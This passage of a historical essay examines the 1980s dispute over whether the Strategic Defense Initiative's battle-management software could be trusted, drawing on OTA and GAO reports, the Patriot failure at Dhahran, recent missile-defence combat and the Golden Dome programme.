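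The absence of such a law put the critics in an awkward position. *Speaking as scientists*, a comparison of the two professions in the Star Wars debate, notes that physicists could appeal to fundamental physical laws, while computer professionals talked about complex systems and how people produce them. But the lack of a law did not help McCarthy's side much either, since, as the Eastport panel pointed out, no law or formula could predict whether a large software project would succeed.

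McCarthy's main example was the telephone network. In a draft letter of 31 July 1985, McCarthy (1985) wrote that AT&T's program for electronic switching had 50 million lines of code and 14,000 interconnections, compared with an estimated 4,500 for SDI. He said it had worked well from the moment AT&T turned it on, although nobody had tested it "in battle". His figures were not very firm, since in his notes from three days earlier he had described the same program as about 10 million instructions long.

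That December, contributors to the Arms-Discussion Digest disagreed about the comparison with the telephone system. Henry Spencer of the University of Toronto defended it in part. He thought the worldwide telephone system was far more complex than anything else people had built, and conceivably more complex than SDI's battle management would ever be, but he did not claim that experience with it necessarily applied to SDI. Barry Shein of Boston University, who had written a few hours earlier, thought the network only seemed reliable. A friend who had developed software at Bell had told him about many of its failures. Someone cut off at a pay phone does not know that 25,000 other calls were cut off too, and by the time they redial, a backup has taken over. Shein's evidence was second-hand, but he had identified an important difference, because a missile defence could not count on a second try.

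Bowyer compares SDI with five other systems, using six properties that make software hard to design and test, and SDI has all six. Telephone switching has to respond in real time and partly depends on coordination between distant computers, but it does not have to interpret sensor images or defeat an intelligent enemy. McCarthy's example is therefore good evidence that a very large program can work, but only weak evidence that SDI's software would.

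His second argument was that engineers could check a program without a war. They could simulate battles "even more complex and more stressing than a real attack", and could prove parts of the program correct while others developed the weapons. Parnas had already objected that a proof shows only that a program meets its specification, which may itself be wrong. To address this, McCarthy wanted the simulated environment to be a program too, so that a proof could cover both the defence and its surroundings. He also wanted the software to adapt to uncertainty about enemy weapons. Such a proof might show that the defence would work against a range of possible attacks, which would be much more useful than a proof about one. But someone would still have to choose the range, and the Soviet Union would have every reason to look for an attack outside it.

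McCarthy also observed that the attacker's countermeasures would depend on programs that were hard to debug. This is a fair point that the critics tended to neglect, though the Soviet Union could practise with its decoys in peacetime.

He was less persuasive about motives. *Statement on SDI* (1985), a draft among his files, granted that there might be a controversy among computer scientists but said "it's not about computer science". It accused the critics of exaggerating their expertise to help the campaign against SDI. Like Parnas's remarks about the panel's motives, this accusation has no bearing on whether the software would work.

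### Simulation and milder tests

The Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, offered more practical remedies. Besides a commander's authorisation, it proposed separate software packages and exhaustive simulation.

Separate packages are easier to write and check than one huge program. Parnas answered that many of the worst surprises come from the way parts interact, so the packages help most when they depend little on each other, as in the decentralised design. There was less disagreement about authorisation than one might expect. At Stanford, Parnas said there was probably enough time for people to decide whether to fire the weapons at all. Their decision would not improve the software once the shooting began.

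Simulation was more important, because without it nobody could test the defence against a large attack. Like Heritage, the Eastport Study Group was enthusiastic about simulation, but it thought that even simulation of "unprecedented thoroughness and finesse" could not completely replace traditional tests, though it could largely do so. The panel wanted "red teams" to invent attacks and several competing simulators, some of them outside the National Test Bed, so that engineers could compare the results. These measures would catch mistakes that only one group had made, but not a false belief about Soviet weapons that everyone shared.

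In 1991 Henry Spencer made a more general defence, arguing that engineers always extrapolate from tests milder than the conditions they have to design for. If so, the critics were holding SDI to a standard that nobody applies to other technologies.

Parnas had already denied that engineers can extrapolate from tests of a program in this way, and the Eastport panel gave him some support, warning that a complex computing system may seem to work perfectly under a light load and then fail under a heavier one, when delays and faults combine in ways nobody anticipated. Spencer's argument is stronger for a decentralised defence, where a larger attack might simply give more battle groups the kind of work they had already practised. But the attacker could concentrate its launches. The panel estimated that a satellite with a range of 2,000 kilometres covers about 2.5 per cent of the Earth's surface.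 If all the missiles rose from one place, only about that fraction of the orbiting weapons could reach them in the boost phase, and a few groups would face the whole attack under conditions far outside those of any milder test.

### A shield that need not be perfect

McCarthy wrote in *Computing for SDI* that "perfection is not required in order to have a deterrent effect." If a defence might stop most of an attack, a Soviet planner could not count on destroying the American missiles, and might decide not to try. The Eastport panel similarly assumed that early versions would make the results of an attack less certain, though it did not expect them to be nearly perfect. It believed that by 2000–2010 a defence could be good enough that no Soviet planner would feel reasonably assured of success.

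At Stanford, Major Simon Worden, scientific adviser to SDIO's director, listed the official requirements for the defence. It must not make a crisis more dangerous, and it had to lead to fewer nuclear weapons, cost less per warhead destroyed than the Soviet countermeasures, keep working when components failed, and survive a direct attack. An imperfect defence could in principle meet all of these. Worden said SDIO now thought defence could be about ten times cheaper than offence. Nobody had yet designed the system when he gave this estimate.

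Cohen and Seitz were reluctant to discuss what the defence was for. When Herbert Lin and Parnas criticised the panel's work in *Science*, Cohen and Seitz (1986) replied in *Star Wars Software* that the panel's study was technical, that it used the word "deterrence" only three times, and that national policy was outside their charter. Yet the panel had adopted the goal of making a Soviet attack uncertain, which was much easier to meet than Reagan's goal.

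Parnas (1986), in *Why We Would Never Trust the SDI Software*, judged SDI by Reagan's original aim of ending the fear of nuclear weapons. He called the aim laudable but argued that an untrustworthy defence could not achieve it, because the United States would still have to rely on deterrence. He had argued earlier, at Stanford, that Americans would keep their missiles and act as if the shield did not exist, while the Soviet Union would have to assume that it worked and would respond in ways that harmed the United States.

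This last argument partly helps the supporters' case, because if Soviet leaders had to plan as though the shield worked, it could influence them even if its builders did not trust it. McCarthy expected that influence to deter an attack, while Parnas expected it to provoke a harmful response. Parnas could not settle that disagreement with his knowledge of software.

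## What the evidence shows on the disputed points

The United States never deployed the defence that Parnas and the Eastport panel argued about, so no battle tested its software. The best evidence from the time comes from two bodies that worked for Congress, not the Pentagon. The Office of Technology Assessment reviewed the software in its 1988 report, with both Parnas and Charles Seitz of the Eastport panel among its advisers. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes, examined SDIO's plans for testing. Since then, several smaller missile defences have been used in wars.

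### How reliable the defence had to be

In 1983 Reagan asked scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". In 1985 he described SDI's purpose as finding technologies with "potential for strengthening deterrence", as quoted in Adams's 1990 Naval Postgraduate School thesis, *A Framework for Understanding the Strategic Defense Initiatives' Software Debates*. SDIO then planned to deploy the defence in three phases. The first would make Soviet planners less sure of what an attack would achieve, and the second would stop them from destroying many military targets. Only the third was meant to eliminate the threat from nuclear missiles. SDIO told the Office of Technology Assessment that neither it nor Reagan had ever aimed at a leakproof shield, which is hard to reconcile with Reagan's words in 1983.

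The Office of Technology Assessment judged that there was "a significant probability (i.e., one large enough to take seriously)" of catastrophic failure in the defence's first, and presumably only, real war. It defined catastrophic failure as performance at 10 per cent or less of what the designers expected. A defence built to destroy 10,000 warheads would meet that definition if it stopped only 1,000. The office admitted that the threshold was arbitrary, and it gave no figure for the probability.

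Newspapers made the finding sound stronger. The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Says ‘Star Wars’ Wouldn’t Work*, published in April 1988, reported that the system "likely would" fail in this way. A probability can be large enough to take seriously and still be well below one half. SDIO disputed even the milder wording, replying that the software problems were manageable and that the armed forces had deployed the Minuteman missile and the Navy's Aegis ship defence without testing either as a complete system.

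The office based its judgement partly on a comparison with software people already trusted. It listed seven features of dependable systems, and the telephone network had all of them. SDI lacked five. Nobody would have used it extensively before it had to work, its environment was unpredictable, a failure would have severe consequences, its requirements would keep changing, and there was no well-understood earlier system for attacking missiles early in flight. Nobody could judge the other two features, a simple design and a disciplined development process, because the design did not yet exist.

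The report also contains evidence against McCarthy's claim that AT&T's switching program had worked well as soon as the company turned it on. People who designed and maintained the switching systems at AT&T's Bell Laboratories wrote to Congress that new equipment "rarely performs reliably" when it is first added to the network, despite rigorous tests. They estimated that the software had about one error per thousand lines at that stage. They were arguing against SDI, but they knew the system better than McCarthy did, and their account agrees with Parnas's view that large programs become reliable through use and repair.

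The report gives more support to the case for a less ambitious defence. The Office of Technology Assessment observed that although the United States could not be certain the defence would work, the Soviet Union could not be certain it would fail. Since a first-phase system would have only a small effect on the strategic balance, the office said, the risk of a software failure "might seem acceptable". It added that a defence the country had little confidence in would be a poor basis for any large shift in nuclear strategy.

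A more modest goal did not always mean simpler software, though. SDIO expected the first phase to stop only a small part of a full attack, and hoped to make up for this by choosing which targets to defend. The Office of Technology Assessment gives an example in which 2,000 warheads attack 1,000 targets. Half the targets face one warhead each, and the other half face three. The defence has 1,000 interceptors that never miss. If it assigns them at random, about 312 targets survive. If it first protects the 500 targets that face a single warhead, then uses the remaining 500 interceptors to defend other targets with three each, 666 survive.

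The second result is more than twice as good, and the whole gain comes from battle management. During the attack, the computers would have to work out where each warhead was going, count the warheads approaching each target and tell warheads from decoys. A mistake at any of these steps would waste interceptors that the defence could not spare.

### Whether simulation could stand in for a battle

SDIO's answer to the testing problem was the National Test Bed, the simulation network that a CPSR group was studying in 1988. According to GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988), SDIO had begun acquiring it in February 1986 and expected to spend more than $900 million on it through fiscal year 1993. By June 1988, SDIO was behind schedule in awarding the main contract, constructing the central building, giving users access to computers and hiring staff.

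CPSR's complaint that nobody could test the defence properly raised a harder problem than ordinary delays, which was how to know whether a simulated attack resembled a real one. The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that nobody would license a pilot who had trained only in a flight simulator, and it found it hard to see where the data to check a simulation would come from. Nobody had observed a mass launch of enemy missiles, the background that many nuclear explosions would create for sensors, or the countermeasures the Soviet Union would choose. A simulator is also a large program, and verifying it may be as hard as verifying the battle-management software.

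This calculation illustrates how much simulation could establish, though SDIO did not propose it as a test plan. Suppose that the software has a 1 in 100 chance of failing catastrophically in any one battle. Its chance of getting through *n* independent battles without such a failure is 0.99ⁿ, which falls just below 5 per cent when *n* is 299. An engineer who saw about 300 independent trials without a catastrophic failure could therefore say, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate was below 1 in 100. Showing that it was below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 such trials.

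If the software fails during the series, the engineers will correct it, and strictly speaking they must then restart the count, because the corrected software is a different program. The number of trials required rules out testing in real battles, but a large computing centre could run 300 simulated ones, so the number is not the main obstacle.

However, the calculation applies only to battles like those simulated. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the real attack includes something the model leaves out, and that the software fails whenever this happens. The chance of failure is then at least 10 per cent, even if the software has worked in a million simulated battles. The simulation also cannot show whether 10 per cent is the right figure.

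In *SDS Software Testing and Evaluation*, Youngblut, Brykczynski and colleagues (1989) reviewed the state of the art in software testing for SDIO at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that advises the Pentagon. They accepted that nobody could do full-scale operational testing in the usual way. They thought that good techniques existed for testing programs that run one step at a time, though industry seldom used them. But they described the technology for testing large programs that run on many computers and must respond immediately as "still in its infancy". They recommended prototypes, simulation and early testing, but warned that testing cannot make badly built software reliable.

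SDIO had trouble carrying out even the tests it had planned. GAO's *Stable Design and Adequate Testing Must Precede Decision to Deploy* (1990) examined whether the president would have enough information to decide in 1993 whether to deploy the first phase. GAO concluded that SDIO might be able to justify delaying or cancelling the system but could not support an informed decision to deploy it.

One reason was that the design had just changed. In January 1990 SDIO adopted Brilliant Pebbles, a plan for several thousand small interceptors in orbit, each able to find and strike a missile largely by itself. They would replace satellites that each carried several interceptors and depended on other satellites and ground stations for tracking and instructions. This brought SDI closer to the decentralised defence that Richard Lipton had proposed at Stanford in 1985. But much of SDIO's earlier testing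 was based on the old design and might no longer be relevant. For example, if a tracking satellite no longer had to send data to the weapons, every simulation of that link was useless.

The models were weak even before this. SDIO's chief engineer for the first phase did not expect his staff to settle the detailed requirements for all its parts until 1994 or 1995, after the president was due to decide. Until then, anyone simulating a sensor or weapon had to guess what it would do. SDIO originally required a test in which simulated attacks ran in real time against actual equipment and software, with people at the controls. It later decided that software models alone would be enough for 1993. Officials acknowledged that this increased the risk. GAO advised Congress not to pay for full-scale development of any part of the first phase until SDIO had settled the design and carried out the original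 test.

The GAO findings count against Commander Offutt's confidence in 1985 that simulation could provide realistic tests, because five years later SDIO did not expect to run its most realistic simulation in time for the decision that depended on it. They also show that a decentralised design could make testing easier only if SDIO kept to that design long enough to test it. They do not prove that simulation could never have worked, since a better-run programme with a stable design would have had more accurate models.

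### What happened to smaller defences in combat

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot missile battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to engage an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. The battery's computer counted time in tenths of a second and multiplied the count by one tenth to convert it to seconds. One tenth cannot be written exactly in binary, so the computer used a value that was slightly too small and lost about a ten-millionth of a second on every count. After 100 hours of continuous running, or 3.6 million counts, the error had grown to about a third of a second. A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time, so the radar searched for it in the wrong place.

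The Army had expected Patriot batteries to move often and run for only a few hours at a time, so it had not noticed the problem in testing. Israeli operators had already reported that accuracy declined during long runs. Engineers had written a correction, but it reached Dhahran the day after the attack.

The case supports Parnas in two ways. An error too small to matter in tests became fatal when soldiers used the system in a way its designers had not expected, and engineers corrected it only because people had been using the system in the field. SDI could not have relied on a correction that arrived the next day. On the other hand, the error disabled only one of the Patriot batteries in the region, and the Eastport panel hoped to limit failures in a similar way by making battle groups independent. But all the batteries ran similar software, so any of them could have failed the same way if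 left on for as long.

Patriot's testing problems were not unusual. GAO's *Mission-Critical Systems* (1992) reviewed earlier GAO reports on 15 military systems and found inadequate testing methods in eight, including Patriot and SDI. The auditors chose these systems because they had problems and warned against treating them as a statistical sample, but the cases do show that the Pentagon often struggled to test software much simpler than SDI's.

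More recent wars provide the best evidence for the other side. The United States now links its Patriot, Aegis and THAAD missile defences through a shared battle-management program. Iran fired more than 200 ballistic missiles on 1 October 2024, and attacked again in June 2025 and March 2026. In a written statement to Congress in 2026, Lieutenant General Collins, who heads the Missile Defense Agency, called these raids on Israel and its neighbours the largest the world had experienced and said that Israeli, American and partner forces had defeated them.

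Collins runs the programme he was praising. Some missiles also got through in June 2025 and killed people in Israel, so "defeated" does not mean that every missile was stopped. Still, the raids show that networked battle-management software can work under heavy attack by a determined enemy. If the critics' argument is read as a claim that such software was impossible, the raids refute it.

The combat record counts less against Parnas's actual argument, because these defences had the advantages that he said SDI would lack. Their operators could study each raid and improve the software before the next one. The missiles carried conventional warheads, so a defence that let a few through could still count as a success. Two hundred missiles is also far fewer than the thousands of warheads in a full Soviet attack. Success achieved through repeated use and repair is little evidence about a defence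 that would have to succeed in its first and only battle.

### Golden Dome

The United States is now attempting something closer to SDI. Early in his second term, President Donald Trump ordered a layered shield over the country, later named Golden Dome, with sensors and interceptors on the ground and in space. The Pentagon has not published the design. In January 2026, the congressional committees that approve its funding complained that they lacked enough budget information to oversee it, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants More Insight into Golden Dome Budget*.

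The cost of Golden Dome is also disputed. The Congressional Budget Office estimated $1.2 trillion in May, and the programme's own projection in August was $180 billion. Defense One's *Golden Dome defenders push back on $1.2T cost estimate* (2026) describes the objection of General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, that the higher figure did not reflect current plans. The programme's defenders declined to explain exactly how they disagreed with it.

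Nine companies are building the command-and-control software, which Guetlein has called the project's "secret sauce". In March 2026 he said a live demonstration had shown the software to be "comparable" so far to older Army and Missile Defense Agency systems, and on course for use by 2028. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Industry Consortium Conducts Live C2 Demonstration for Golden Dome* notes that he did not discuss the details. Military leaders also expect artificial intelligence to play a key role in the command system, according to Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* (2026).

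Golden Dome has focused its testing on software much earlier than SDI did. Its first two large tests, one at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico in June, were meant to check the software and the links between sensors and weapons. Guetlein's deputy, Lieutenant General Brian Gibson, said in DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) that the programme had designed them to be "the biggest that we've ever done". He said he wanted to "learn where failure is" and that bigger tests would follow over the next year, though they depended on money Congress had not yet approved.

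This is a sensible way to develop software, and it lets engineers repair errors before a war. It does not show how the complete system would perform against a large attack by Russia or China. The public accounts of the tests also come from the officers in charge, who have released few results.

Outside reviewers have so far said more about the hardware. The title of GAO's *Missile Warning Satellites* (2026), a report on a set of military satellites, urges the Space Development Agency to be "more realistic and transparent" about risk. According to SatNews' *GAO Report Warns of Technological and Schedule Risks in SDA Missile Tracking* (2026), GAO's main criticism is that the agency overestimated how ready some critical technology was. This affects the software indirectly, because engineers cannot realistically test how battle management handles a sensor's data until they know what the sensor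 will deliver. GAO made the same complaint about SDI in 1990.

The question of how reliable the shield must be has also returned. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) gives Golden Dome's aims as stopping attacks by rogue states and stopping decapitation strikes, which are meant to destroy a country's leadership. These attacks are smaller than the one Reagan wanted to defeat, and engineers could come closer to rehearsing them. But a decapitation strike might involve only a few missiles with very little warning, and a defence against it must not let many through.

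### Why the physicists carried more weight

Physicists and computer scientists both told the public that SDI would not work as Reagan had promised, but the physicists spoke with more authority. Rebecca Slayton, a historian of science and technology, explains the difference in *Speaking as scientists*. Physicists disagreed among themselves too, but the natural laws they all accepted helped them reach some consensus. Computer professionals remained divided between theory and practice and reached less agreement than the physicists did.

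The time an interceptor needs to reach its target can be calculated from its speed and the distance. A supporter of SDI could propose a faster interceptor or a closer satellite, but could not dispute the arithmetic. But when Parnas said that nobody could make the software trustworthy, a supporter could reply that he had not seen the right design.

Computer scientists also disagreed unusually publicly. Frederick Brooks, one of the most respected writers on software engineering, told a Senate committee that he saw "no reason" why engineers could not build SDI's software with existing methods. Yet the Office of Technology Assessment also quotes his warnings that no invention was likely to make software much more reliable, and that the hardest part of building a program was deciding exactly what it should do. Bell Laboratories staff also disagreed: while some engineers were telling Congress that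 new telephone equipment rarely worked reliably at first, executive Solomon Buchsbaum told the Senate that the telephone network had already demonstrated most of what SDI's battle management needed.

Slayton places these disputes in a political culture that expects certainty from scientists. Parnas and CPSR had a good argument about how little anyone could know before the first battle. But it rested on experience with large programs, and people with similar experience disagreed about what that experience showed, so a senator who wanted a definite answer could find a distinguished computer scientist to support either side.
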